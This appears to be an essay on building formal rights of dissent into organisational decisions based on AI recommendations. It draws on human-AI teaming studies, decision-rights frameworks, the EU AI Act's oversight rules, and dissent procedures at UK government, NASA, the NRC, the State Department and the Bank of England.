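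The bail study supports one kind of dissent. A colleague who objected whenever a typical judge overrode the algorithm would have improved that judge's record. In a company, the equivalent is an analyst who objects when the chief executive rejects a sound forecast. But Angelova and colleagues found that a tenth of judges did know better than the algorithm, and a company can't identify the few people like them without a record of overrides and results.

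### Whether stronger models change the picture

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments in which people worked with AI, using standard deviations to compare different tasks. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the result depended on which was stronger alone. The combination beat the person by 0.46 when the person was stronger, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. The losses occurred in making decisions rather than creating content, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), and there was no clear overall loss among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

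Most of those experiments used older systems that sorted cases into categories, but the result has so far held for newer models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the review with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the original. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination trailed the better of the two by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outliers. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though other features of those experiments might explain that. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data for this update, with only small human checks. The update also covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so it provides little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

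*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) used a more recent model, GPT-5.1, and its results make the cause of the losses easier to see. The researchers asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, and selected the cars so that the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Participants rejected the advice in 30.5% of all cases: 20.8% where it was correct and 9.7% where it was wrong.

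The participants were better than chance at telling wrong advice from right, rejecting about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. But right advice was three times as common, so about two-thirds of their rejections were mistakes. They got between 62% and 67% of cases right, depending on what they saw on screen, and would have got 75% right by accepting all the advice.

Some participants could also see separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications. When these agreed, people rejected only 25% of the AI's wrong advice, instead of 37.5%. Yet Mishra and colleagues had arranged the cases so that agreement was unrelated to accuracy, and both assessments came from the same model. A slide showing that two analyses reached the same conclusion could similarly discourage a valid objection.

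People can still improve the results of capable AI systems. In the quiz experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI answered 81.7% of questions correctly. The people alone answered slightly more than a third correctly, and the best AI on each team about three-quarters. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI answers, so the people contributed mainly by judging which AI answer to accept. Executives comparing two AI-generated plans might help in the same way, although plans, unlike quiz questions, don't have one correct answer.

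Seeing the AI's answer first can weaken a person's contribution. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that, on questions where the AI's confidence was low, showing people its top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right but brought no significant gain when it was wrong. Seeing the model's output directly led participants to adopt its wrong answers more often than not.

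Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested an arrangement that avoids this problem. A person and an AI system judge a case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this with more than 41,000 existing human judgments on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest. In all ten datasets, the arrangement was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

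Independent tiebreakers did better overall because people were reluctant to change their minds. When correct AI advice contradicted them, people accepted it only 34% of the time, whereas tiebreakers sided with the correct AI 71% of the time. Tiebreakers were worse at catching the AI's errors, rejecting its wrong judgments 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people defending their own view. But the AI was right in 77% of cases overall, so the gains outweighed the losses.

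### An example with 100 recommendations

A person can be good at spotting an AI system's mistakes and still be wrong in most of her objections. Suppose the system makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 90 are right. A colleague objects to 6 of the 10 wrong ones and 9 of the 90 right ones. She is six times as likely to object to a wrong recommendation as to a right one, so she tells them apart better than the car buyers did. Even so, only 6 of her 15 objections are justified.

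If the decision owner ignores her, all 10 errors remain. If he reverses the decision every time she objects, he fixes 6 errors but creates 9, leaving 13 in total, including the 4 she missed. If someone instead reviews the 15 contested cases and settles 80% of them correctly, 7 errors remain: 3 from the review and the 4 that nobody contested. At that accuracy, reviewing her objections leaves fewer errors than either ignoring them or always acting on them.

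This works only if the reviewer gets more than 60% of the contested cases right, because siding with the AI every time would settle 9 of the 15 correctly. The tiebreakers in Berger and colleagues suggest that this isn't guaranteed. A reviewer who backed correct AI judgments and rejected wrong ones as often as they did would leave about 9.8 errors in this example, hardly better than ignoring every objection.

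Those tiebreakers could not hear the objector's reasons or look for new evidence. A reviewer who can telephone the shop manager and ask about the roadworks ought to do better, though none of these experiments measured how much better. The organisation should therefore treat an 80% success rate as a target and test whether its reviewers reach it, rather than assume that a committee will do so just by meeting.

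The benefit of review also shrinks as the AI improves. In the table, the objector still catches 60% of wrong recommendations and contests 10% of right ones, and the reviewer is still 80% accurate.

| AI recommendations that are right | Objections per 100 | Errors if the owner ignores them | Errors if the owner obeys them | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15 | 10 | 13 | 7 |
| 95% | 12.5 | 5 | 11.5 | 4.5 |
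| 98% | 11 | 2 | 10.6 | 3 |

Once the AI is right more than 96% of the time, this review does more harm than good. The company would then need a better reviewer or an objector who picks her cases more carefully. A high score on a public benchmark doesn't show that a system is right 96% of the time on the company's own decisions, and many strategic choices have no agreed right answer, so accuracy on them can't be calculated.

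For most decisions, an objection should trigger a review, and the decision should change only if the review supports the objection. Reversing the decision automatically makes sense when objections of that kind are usually right, or when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

### When one mistake costs more than another

So far, every error has counted equally. Suppose instead that following a wrong recommendation does *k* times as much harm as reversing a right one, and count the harm of one needless reversal as 1. If all the objections are ignored, the total harm is 10*k*. If they are all obeyed, it is 4*k* + 9, from the 4 missed errors and the 9 needless reversals. If they are reviewed, and the review is equally good at spotting right and wrong recommendations, it is 5.2*k* + 1.8.

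Review leads to the smallest losses when *k* is between about 0.4 and 6. Above 6, acting on every objection is better, even though most objections are mistaken. A recommendation to release a medical device could fall in this range if a needless delay costs a few weeks' sales and a dangerous fault could kill a patient. Below about 0.4, ignoring the objections leads to the smallest losses. This might apply when an AI system recommends shutting down machinery because of a possible gas leak, since overruling a correct warning would be far worse than stopping work unnecessarily.

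Reviews also take time and money. In the original example, the company carries out 15 reviews to prevent 3 errors, or 5 reviews per error avoided. That is well worth doing when an officer can check the answer in minutes, such as whether West Ham played Maccabi Tel Aviv on a particular date, but it may be a poor use of a board's time if each review takes two weeks and the decision is about the colour of the packaging.

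A rule that every objection reverses the decision may also encourage objections from colleagues who want to block a project for their own reasons. The 9 mistaken objections in the example could then become 20, and the owner would need a much higher value of *k* to justify obeying every objection.

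## Writing down who may object and what an objection does

An objection can lead to a review only if somebody has settled in advance who may object and who must act on the objection. Maria Park's warning at Krafton obliged nobody to do anything. A written right of dissent gives whoever holds a named role the authority to object to a decision and sets out what happens when they do. The best time to write one is before anybody knows which side of a dispute they will be on.

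### Five grades of objection

A comment is the weakest grade. Anyone the decision owner consults can make one, on any grounds, and the owner can ignore it. Comments take little effort and bring in facts such as the roadworks near the shop, so it makes sense to invite many. But a comment can disappear without anyone having rejected it. West Midlands Police wrote down the warning from the Community Security Trust's representative, but nobody had to answer it.

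The decision owner must answer a recorded objection in writing. The owner can still go ahead, but must give a reason that others can later compare with the result. This grade fails when the reply doesn't address the objection, as when the owner writes only "Noted" or repeats the case for the decision at greater length. A stricter rule would require the owner to say which of the objector's facts or judgements they dispute and what evidence would change the owner's mind.

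Escalation passes an unresolved objection to someone above or outside the decision owner's line, who can confirm the decision or send it back. Ministerial directions in British government and NASA's dissent procedure are long-standing ways of putting a dispute on record or sending it upwards. Escalation fails if the recipient backs the owner out of habit, or if staff see it as an attack on their boss and never use it. An organisation can reduce this reluctance among staff by sending unresolved objections up automatically, so the objector doesn't have to ask.

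A hold delays a decision for a fixed time while somebody reviews the objection. But the delay can itself settle the matter, for instance if a rival buys a company the executives were considering buying. A manager who can renew a hold every fortnight can in effect veto the decision. Each hold therefore needs a reviewer, an end date and a rule against renewal.

A veto stops a decision unless a higher authority reverses the veto. It suits narrow questions on which the holder has a separate duty, such as whether a plan is legal. But approval powers tend to expand. The consultancy Bain describes a medical device company whose regulatory team had to approve marketing brochures and ended up ruling on their colours. The company then limited the team to checking that the text complied with federal regulations. That team may only have been conscientious, but a veto holder can also use the power to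 protect a department's territory. A vague ground for objecting, such as "risk", makes it hard to tell which motive is at work.

No standard fixes the terms of each grade. These would be a reasonable starting point for a large decision:

| Grade | Holder | Grounds | Deadline | Duty to reply | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | Anyone consulted | Any | Before the list of options is final | None | Decision owner |
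| Recorded objection | Named managers whose work the decision affects | Wrong evidence, a missing option or a harm left out | Two or three weeks after seeing the evidence | Owner replies in writing within a week | Decision owner, with reasons |
| Escalation | Anyone whose recorded objection is unresolved | The reply did not deal with the objection | A few days after the reply | Recipient rules in writing, within about a week | The recipient |
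| Hold | One or two senior people outside the owner's line | New evidence, or harm that nobody could undo | Before the first irreversible step | Reviewer reports before the hold ends | Chief executive or board; otherwise it lapses |
| Veto | A specialist with a legal or safety duty | One stated subject | Before the decision takes effect | Holder gives reasons; a higher authority answers any appeal | That higher authority |

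### What RACI, DARE and RAPID leave open

Many companies have a chart of decision roles, and the most common kind is RACI, which stands for responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. *What Companies Get Wrong About Decision Rights* (Greer, Jordan and Sytch, 2026) explains that the accountable person makes the final decision after debating it with two to four responsible people. Others are consulted for their expertise or informed so that they can help carry out the decision. Consulted people therefore know that they will be asked for their opinion, but not what happens if they object. Keller Executive Search, a recruitment firm, points out that someone who can block a decision looks the same on the chart as an adviser who can't.

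Even the basic roles can confuse people. Greer and colleagues polled 30 partners at a consultancy that had used RACI for years. The partners split evenly over whether the accountable person or the responsible person had the final say. An objector there could easily take a complaint to the wrong partner.

They also describe a venture capital firm that turned down a start-up later worth more than a billion dollars. The associate who had researched the deal wanted to invest, but a senior partner dominated the discussion and in effect decided against it, relying on general experience of the sector. They think the associate should have been the accountable person. A smaller change would have been to let the associate record an objection, which the partner would have had to answer by saying what was wrong with the research. This is a single case of a missed success, and firms seldom review the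 start-ups they were right to turn down.

*The limits of RACI*, from the consultancy McKinsey, recommends a different chart called DARE, which stands for deciders, advisers, recommenders and execution stakeholders. Only the deciders have votes. Advisers have a voice but cannot delay a decision by demanding more data, analysis or debate. Ruling out a hold in this way is sensible for routine decisions but risky for irreversible ones.

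Bain's own scheme, RAPID, comes closer to stating what an objection does. Its roles are recommend, agree, perform, input and decide. People in the input role only advise. Bain now suggests that AI can fill this role too, for example by forecasting demand while a buyer decides whether to trust the forecast. An objection from someone in the agree role carries more weight, because the person drafting the recommendation must try to find a version the objector can accept.

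Bain's accounts differ on what happens if they can't. The older *Who has the "D"?* gives the holder of the agree role a veto, but requires the holder to either offer an alternative or take the issue to the decider. In its current guidance, Bain says the role carries no veto and has the recommender report the disagreement to the decider. Bain's *RAPID® Decision Making* also leaves the final call to the decider. Since the decider can settle the dispute in both versions, the agree role is a strong check on whoever drafts the recommendation but a weak one on the decision owner. At Krafton, the role would have guaranteed that Park's warning reached Changhan Kim, but the warning reached him anyway. A company that uses RAPID still needs a way to take objections beyond the decider.

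People can keep objecting to decisions after their formal role is reduced. In a Forbes post, three Bain partners describe a division of the chipmaker Intel that gave one planning manager the final say over which products to develop. Some of the product managers, who could now only give input, kept second-guessing the decisions until the division's head reinforced the new roles. A recorded objection could give people in that position a way to register their disagreement, and one written reply would then close the matter.

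### Disagree and commit

"Disagree and commit" means arguing before a decision and then carrying it out fully, even after losing the argument. Amazon lists it among its leadership principles. *McKinsey's advice on how to collaborate better*, a post for finance teams, mentions it as a way forward when several deciders are stuck. The idea makes sense because if half the managers carry out a plan reluctantly and it fails, nobody can tell whether the plan or the effort was at fault.

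The phrase covers how people should behave after the argument but omits most of what an objector needs beforehand. It doesn't require anyone to record or answer the disagreement. It also doesn't specify who should give way, so in practice the junior person probably will. Nor does it set an end date for the commitment, which is easy to fix when a decision is based on an AI forecast, because colleagues can compare the forecast with what happens. They can commit on the understanding that the decision's owner will reopen it if sales miss the forecast by an agreed margin.

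Committing to a decision should not require anyone to pretend they agreed with it. A finance director can help carry out an acquisition she opposed without telling the board that the executives were unanimous.

### Matching the grade to the decision

Bain advises companies to limit input on "two-way door" decisions, which they can easily adjust or undo. Comments are usually enough for these, because the organisation can correct a mistake after seeing the results. Recorded objections are worth the extra work when reversing the decision would be possible but expensive. If a mistake would be both costly and permanent, somebody should also be able to escalate the objection and pause the decision. The case for a veto depends less on the amount of money than on the subject, since even a small purchase can be illegal and a large sum doesn't by itself call for a veto.

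Many decisions include both reversible and irreversible steps. A company can announce that it is considering a closure and later change its mind, but it will struggle to rehire skilled workers who have found other jobs. The hold should apply to the irreversible step, so that preparation can continue during the review. This matters more when AI agents carry out the plan, since an agent may send layoff notices within minutes of approval.

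Organisations can also save the stronger grades for unusual cases. Bain gives the example of a retail bank whose finance and risk departments had to approve every direct mail campaign, even one identical to the last. After the bank wrote guidelines, only new offers or mailings to new groups needed approval. A company could treat an AI pricing tool the same way, allowing only comments on price changes of up to, say, 3%, and recorded objections to larger ones.

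Whatever the grade, the person who ran the AI analysis should not be its only reviewer. That person chose the data and worded the question, may have dropped an option, and is likely to overlook the same things again. They should still answer the reviewer's questions, because they know best how they got the result.

Rules for AI developers make a related distinction between risk ownership and risk assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how companies that build general-purpose AI models should divide responsibility for the most serious risks. They must allocate four responsibilities: risk ownership, risk assurance, oversight and support. Analysing a factory closure is a much smaller matter, but it also benefits from having one person own the analysis and another vouch for it.

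### What the EU AI Act asks of human overseers

The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk systems, which are mainly about design. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must build them so people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system.

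The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. A junior employee who can see that a score is wrong but needs a director's permission to change it would not have that authority. If deployers have reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the regulator.

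Both articles are about people's power over the AI system. They don't give a colleague the right to object when the overseer accepts a bad recommendation or rejects a good one. The closest rule to a compulsory second opinion covers systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border authorities.

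Most boardroom uses of AI fall outside these rules. High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products, covered by the Act's Annex I, and systems for the uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, credit and policing. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Annex III list is exhaustive, and classification depends on the purpose the provider intended. The list includes scoring the creditworthiness of people but not of companies. A general tool that forecasts sales or ranks acquisition targets would normally fall outside it too, regardless of how much money is at stake.

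Decisions about staff are the main exception. The draft guidelines count redundancy as a form of termination, and they cover systems meant for decisions that a person formally makes but bases significantly on the system's output. A tool for choosing which workers to dismiss would therefore normally be high-risk, but the demand forecast that led to the closure probably would not. A product sold specifically to recommend which factories to shut is harder to classify, because its output directly affects people's jobs.

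None of these oversight duties applies yet, because lawmakers postponed them in 2026. The duties will start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* adds that Annex III systems already in use before the 2027 date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. For most executive decisions, then, an organisation that wants a right of dissent will have to write its own.

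### A charter for closing a factory

The document should be short. Greer and colleagues describe an e-commerce company whose managers listed thousands of decisions in spreadsheets, with roles for each, and whose teams looked at the spreadsheets once. They also recommend that the people who will have to live with the roles help assign them.

Suppose a company makes ovens at three factories. An AI system forecasts that demand will fall from 500,000 ovens a year to 390,000. Two of the factories can make 400,000 between them, so the chief operating officer (COO) proposes to close the third, at Eastfield, which would save about €200,000 a week. Before the forecast arrived, the executives had agreed on who could object, and they now add the dates. The finished charter would have a person's name beside each role.

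| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to close Eastfield, run it on one shift or move another product there |
| Decision owner | COO |
| AI analysis | A planning analyst ran it and answers questions. A finance analyst outside the COO's department reviews it, using separately collected order data |
| Material shared with everyone named here, 11 January 2027 | The forecast and its range; errors in past forecasts; data sources and their dates; the model version; all prompts and outputs, including discarded runs; any options that somebody removed |
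| Comments, by 22 January | Eastfield staff, worker representatives, sales and purchasing, who receive a summary of the material. Any grounds; no duty to reply |
| Recorded objections, by 29 January | Factory manager and the directors of sales, supply and human resources. Grounds: wrong evidence, a missing option or a harm left out. The COO replies in writing by 5 February |
| Escalation, by 10 February | The same four people, if the reply leaves their objection unresolved. The chair of the board's audit committee confirms the proposal or sends it back, with reasons, by 19 February |
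| Decision | 22 February at the earliest |
| Hold, by 26 February | Finance director, once, until 19 March at the latest. Ground: new evidence that could change the decision. The finance analyst reviews it and reports before the hold ends. No redundancy notices or machinery sales before 1 March, or during a hold. The chief executive can end the hold early, with written reasons |
| Veto, by 26 February | Company's chief lawyer, only if the closure would break the law or a binding contract. The board can reverse it by 12 March, after taking outside legal advice |
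| Review | On 30 June 2027, before the last shift, the head of internal audit compares orders from March to May with the forecast. If they are more than 10% higher, the COO must reopen the decision. Final review of costs and savings on 30 June 2028 |

The charter adds to any legal duty to consult the workforce and doesn't replace it.

Sharing the forecast's range and past errors changes the discussion. If demand matches the central forecast, the other two factories can make 10,000 more ovens a year than the company needs. But if the system's past forecasts were off by 6% on average, an underestimate of that size would mean demand of about 413,000 ovens, more than those factories can make.

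Suppose the sales director objects that a hotel chain may order 30,000 ovens a year, which would raise demand to 420,000. The COO replies that the chain hasn't signed anything. The sales director escalates the objection, and the chair of the audit committee confirms the proposal because similar deals have fallen through before. On 24 February, two days after the COO decides to close Eastfield, the chain says it will decide by 12 March. That is new evidence, so the finance director calls a hold.

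The three-week hold costs about €600,000 in lost savings. If closing Eastfield by mistake would cost €12 million in lost orders and rented capacity, the hold is worth it as long as it has more than a 5% chance of preventing that mistake. If the company could undo the closure for €500,000, the hold would cost more than the mistake.

If the chain signs, the COO must find capacity for another 20,000 ovens a year or keep Eastfield open. If it doesn't, the hold lapses and the closure goes ahead. The sales director then helps carry it out without having to say she agrees, and on 30 June she will find out whether orders are high enough to reopen the question.

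## Formal dissent in government and safety agencies

The oven company's charter is fictional, but several public bodies have had written rules for objecting for decades. Their experience shows how people use such rules when careers and large sums are at stake. The rules were all designed for an older problem than AI advice, in which one person makes a decision based on other people's analysis and a colleague thinks the decision is wrong.

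### UK accounting officers and ministerial directions

Every central government organisation in the UK has an accounting officer, usually its most senior official, who is personally accountable to Parliament for how it uses public money. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* gives the officer four tests for any spending proposal. Regularity requires a legal basis, a budget and Treasury approval. Propriety covers standards of public conduct and commitments to Parliament. Value for money is how the proposal compares with the alternatives, including doing nothing, and feasibility is whether the department can carry it out accurately, sustainably and on time.

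When a proposal fails a test, the officer first looks for a way to change it. If there isn't one and the minister still wants to go ahead, the officer must ask for a written direction and name the test that the proposal fails. Once the minister gives the direction, the officer must follow it "without further ado". The officer also sends the papers to the Treasury, the head of the National Audit Office, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee and the separate committee of MPs that covers the department. The department publishes the officer's request and the minister's direction unless the public interest requires confidentiality, and even then the same recipients get copies.

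The objection makes the minister sign for a choice that the officer has declined to defend, but nobody above the minister rules on it. The signature doesn't make improper spending proper, and it gives no protection in court if the spending is unlawful. The officer should keep trying to bring the policy up to standard and, if circumstances change, must consider whether a new direction is needed.

Unlike most objectors, accounting officers must object once they conclude that a proposal fails to meet the required standards. Those who sit on the board of a public body must even vote against a proposal that conflicts with their duties, rather than abstain. A compulsory objection should look less disloyal, since the official can point to the rule. But the official must first judge that the proposal fails, and nerves may affect that judgement. In 2016 the National Audit Office's *Accountability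 to Parliament for taxpayers’ money* found that accounting officers appeared to lack the confidence to challenge ministers, partly because civil servants saw standing up to a minister as bad for their careers. Prospect's *No minister* also suggests that asking for a ministerial direction may limit a permanent secretary's career, while ministers rarely seem to suffer even when they should not have given it.

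An official may request a direction because they can't reach a judgement, not only because they think the minister is wrong. In February 2026 the prime minister wanted to approve a severance package for the departing Cabinet Secretary, Chris Wormald, that exceeded his contractual entitlement. Catherine Little, the Cabinet Office's accounting officer, was satisfied that the payment was regular and feasible. Little (2026) explained in *Letter from Cat Little CB* that she could not reach a conclusion on value for money in the time available. On propriety, precedent left the decision to the prime minister because the Cabinet Secretary manages the permanent secretaries. The Cabinet Office's *Cabinet Secretary ministerial direction* (2026) contains her request and his direction, both published the day she wrote. It is useful for officials to be able to record that they are uncertain, and an organisation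 that accepts only disagreement will lose that information.

Officials seldom use the procedure. In an article written after the pandemic began, Prospect counted 89 directions since 1990, fewer than three a year across government. According to Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds*, ministers issued seven in 2018, five in 2019 and 19 in 2020. Most of the 2020 directions concerned support for businesses, and some others allowed departments to exceed their spending limits. The officials involved could not show that the schemes met the usual tests, but few of them can have thought that the government should do nothing about the pandemic. A direction let the work proceed without anyone pretending that the schemes met those tests.

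These counts don't measure how often officials change a minister's mind, because a direction exists only when the minister has decided to go ahead. Durrant writes in *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit* that ministers normally choose something else when they hear that a policy may be poor value or unworkable. Nobody knows how many of those changes are partly due to the threat of a published letter. The public count may also be incomplete. The official list, *Ministerial Directions*, has no entries for 2011 to 2014, and a Treasury minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2026) confirms that the government doesn't publish information about confidential directions.

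In June 2015 the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary asked ministers for a formal direction before paying £3 million to Kids Company, a charity for vulnerable young people, because he doubted that the grant was value for money. Two ministers told him to pay. The charity closed in August, within days of receiving the money. His objection did not stop the payment, but MPs investigating the collapse could see who had objected and who had overruled him.

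The scheme remains in force. HM Treasury added guidance on unusual spending to the rulebook in April 2026, according to its *Novel, Contentious or Repercussive Spending* (2026), which is addressed to accounting officers.

### NASA's formal dissent and technical authority

An accounting officer is near the top of a department, but NASA, the US space agency, had to find a way for much more junior people to be heard. In January 2003, a piece of foam struck the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Spaceflight Now recounts that engineers reviewing the film thought the foam might have damaged the shuttle and tried to get pictures of the left wing in orbit. Managers never obtained them. The damaged wing failed during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died.

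The board that investigated the accident recommended an independent engineering authority, responsible for technical requirements and any waivers of them. It wanted the authority to be funded directly by NASA headquarters and to have no responsibility for a programme's cost or schedule. NASA first planned a system of individual warrant holders, but later settled on the arrangement that Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023) describe in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a seminar for engineers at the agency's Goddard centre. Project managers run the work, while engineering and safety staff have separate funding and report through separate chains. A third chain covers health and medical questions.

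Formal dissent uses these chains. Once a decision has been made, anyone, regardless of seniority, may formally dissent if they believe the decision is against NASA's interests and important enough for higher management to review. Preferring another design is not enough. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a presentation on an earlier version of the scheme, lists "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" among the opinions that don't qualify.

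In NASA's formal dissent process, the two sides first agree on what the disagreement is. Each then sets out its view of the risks, and a manager decides. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal to higher levels, and the rules forbid retribution for dissenting. At Goddard, appeals go from the project's lead systems engineer through the branch, division, directorate and centre heads to NASA's chief engineer, the associate administrator and finally the administrator.

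People in the technical authority chain also have duties towards the dissenter. Hyde and colleagues expect them to seek out staff who may disagree, explain the dissenter's reasoning to the project manager and try to settle the matter without a formal filing. If that fails, they should guide the dissenter through the process and make sure the necessary data are collected and presented in time. Under most dissent policies, people may speak up but have to build their case alone, against a project team with its own analysts.

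Engineers at Goddard use the word "churn" for a dispute that drags on because nobody files a formal dissent. Hyde and colleagues say the most common form occurs when a team accepts a technical risk, somebody still strongly disagrees, and the argument keeps distracting everyone. They also count threatening a formal dissent to delay a programme as churn. A formal route therefore helps the decision owner too, because a persistent objector can use it to get a final answer.

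NASA's older presentation mentions many dissents that led to changes but gives no total or success rate. Goddard's rules require a record of each outcome, but without published totals outsiders can't tell how often dissenters win.

### Dissent during the Starliner flight

Boeing's Starliner capsule severely tested the scheme in 2024. Five thrusters failed as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station, and NASA spent much of the summer deciding whether to bring them home in it. Investigators later interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes the investigators' finding that optimistic presentations by "strong personalities" at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew programme discouraged dissenting views. One interviewee compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill", and others described yelling in meetings. Some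 staff felt that they had to prove the capsule was unsafe, when the burden of proof should have been on Boeing.

Meetings had no published agenda, so people attended all of them to avoid missing the decision on the crew's return. A member of NASA's safety advisory panel said that declaring a mishap or a close call during the flight would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide.

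The cautious side prevailed, and Starliner came back empty in September. The astronauts returned on another craft the following March. During Starliner's descent, a thruster in the crew module failed, leaving only one to control one axis of movement. The investigators concluded that losing that one as well would have killed anyone aboard. It is unclear whether anybody filed a formal dissent, so the decision can't be credited to the formal process. NASA has since accepted that its wish to have two companies able to fly crews influenced engineering and operational decisions. Separate funding and reporting lines were supposed to keep out that kind of pressure.

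The technical authority has also been under strain for other reasons. In June 2025, NASA executives told staff that they wanted to make it more "efficient" and asked how much the agency should spend on oversight, according to KVIA. More than 280 current and former employees then signed a public declaration against this and other changes, according to Scientific American's *NASA Staff Rebuke White House Cuts in Rare Public Dissent*. An early count in NNPA's *"Voyager Declaration" Warns NASA Missions at Risk from Budget Ax* listed 131 named and 156 anonymous signatories. People withhold their names for many reasons, but a ban on retribution had evidently not reassured everyone. NASA's press secretary replied that the agency would never compromise on safety.

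NASA announced that its associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, also became chief engineer in 2026. The two posts were separate steps in the chain that Hyde and colleagues described, so a dissenter at Goddard may now get one fewer fresh hearing before reaching the administrator. The same reorganisation made the mission directorates, which run the programmes, report directly to the administrator. That keeps the chief engineer out of their line of command, though the centre directors still report to Kshatriya. In its 2025 report, NASA's safety panel named technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges. The panel's principles for technical authority include adequate resources and independence from cost and schedule pressure, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*.

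### Two procedures at the nuclear regulator

*Stifling Dissent* (2020), a comparison of US agencies, distinguishes between channels that only make leaders aware of dissent and channels that investigate the dispute and reach a conclusion. Agencies whose disputes are mostly technical tend to have the second kind. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, has one procedure for dissent before a decision and another for dissent after it.

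Before the agency issues a document, the staff responsible for its contents normally have to concur. Under the non-concurrence process, an employee who disagrees can refuse to concur and give written reasons. Managers must respond in writing, and the person who signs the document sees the whole exchange before signing. The signatory can still issue the document unchanged, but can't later claim that everyone agreed.

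Once the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has taken a position, an employee can file a differing professional opinion. A small panel that wasn't involved in the original decision examines the dispute, and the employee can propose candidates for one of its seats. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides, and the employee can appeal to a higher official. The NRC can publish the file if the employee agrees.

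Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. He argued that new findings about nearby earthquake faults meant the plant no longer met the terms of its licence, and that it should stop operating until its owner showed it complied. The panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal in 2014. Such a procedure can work properly even if it rejects most objections. Peck got a reasoned answer from people who had not made the original judgement, and the published file let outside engineers assess both sides.

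The NRC's current directive on differing professional opinions, approved in July 2023, introduced a rapid resolution process, new time targets and a meeting at the start of each appeal (NRC, 2023). It also gives the agency more people to handle cases by letting deputy office directors decide them and senior advisers chair panels. These revisions suggest that cases had been taking too long. The directive also refers staff to a separate policy on allegations of retaliation for raising safety concerns, which suggests that the agency recognizes that a ban on retaliation needs enforcement.

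### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could send disagreements about foreign policy directly to senior officials in Washington. It is for substantive policy, not personal grievances. Under the rules in force in the early 2020s, the department's policy planning staff acknowledged each message within days, circulated it to the secretary of state and other leaders, and normally replied in substance within 30 to 60 working days. The rules prohibited reprisals and kept the messages confidential, but they did not require anyone to reconsider the policy.

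The best-known dissent messages have had many signatories and little visible effect. In 2016, 51 officials called for military strikes against the Syrian government, but the Obama administration kept its policy. In January 2017, about a thousand people signed a message against the new president's ban on travel from seven mainly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary said publicly that diplomats who objected should either support the administration's programme or leave. Anyone considering signing a later message would have known about this response as well as the rules on reprisals.

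In April 1971 Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dacca, sent Washington a telegram in which his staff condemned the US government's silence over the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. The administration didn't change its policy and soon moved him out of the post.

In July 2021, 23 officials at the American embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and urged the State Department to speed up evacuations. The Taliban took the city a month later. When a congressional committee demanded the message in 2023, the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, resisted because he worried that future dissenters might stay silent if they expected publication, but he eventually let members read a redacted copy. His concern was reasonable, but confidentiality also protects leaders who ignore a good warning. The British approach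 of publishing the official's letter works partly because the official, unlike a junior diplomat, is protected by seniority and a legal duty, and writes knowing that the letter will be public.

### Votes and open letters at the Bank of England

The nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee set the UK's main interest rate by voting, with one vote each, so a dissenting member doesn't have to persuade a superior. Five are senior Bank officials, including the governor. The chancellor, the UK's finance minister, appoints the other four from outside the Bank. Each member is individually accountable for their vote, which the Bank publishes with the decision.

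Members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee often disagree, and the governor is sometimes outvoted. In June 2007 Governor Mervyn King voted to raise the interest rate and lost by five votes to four. The committee raised it the following month. In August 2025 four members voted for no change, four for a quarter-point cut and one for a half-point cut. No option had a majority, so the committee held a second vote for the first time in its history. The member who had favoured the larger cut supported the smaller one, which passed by five votes to four.

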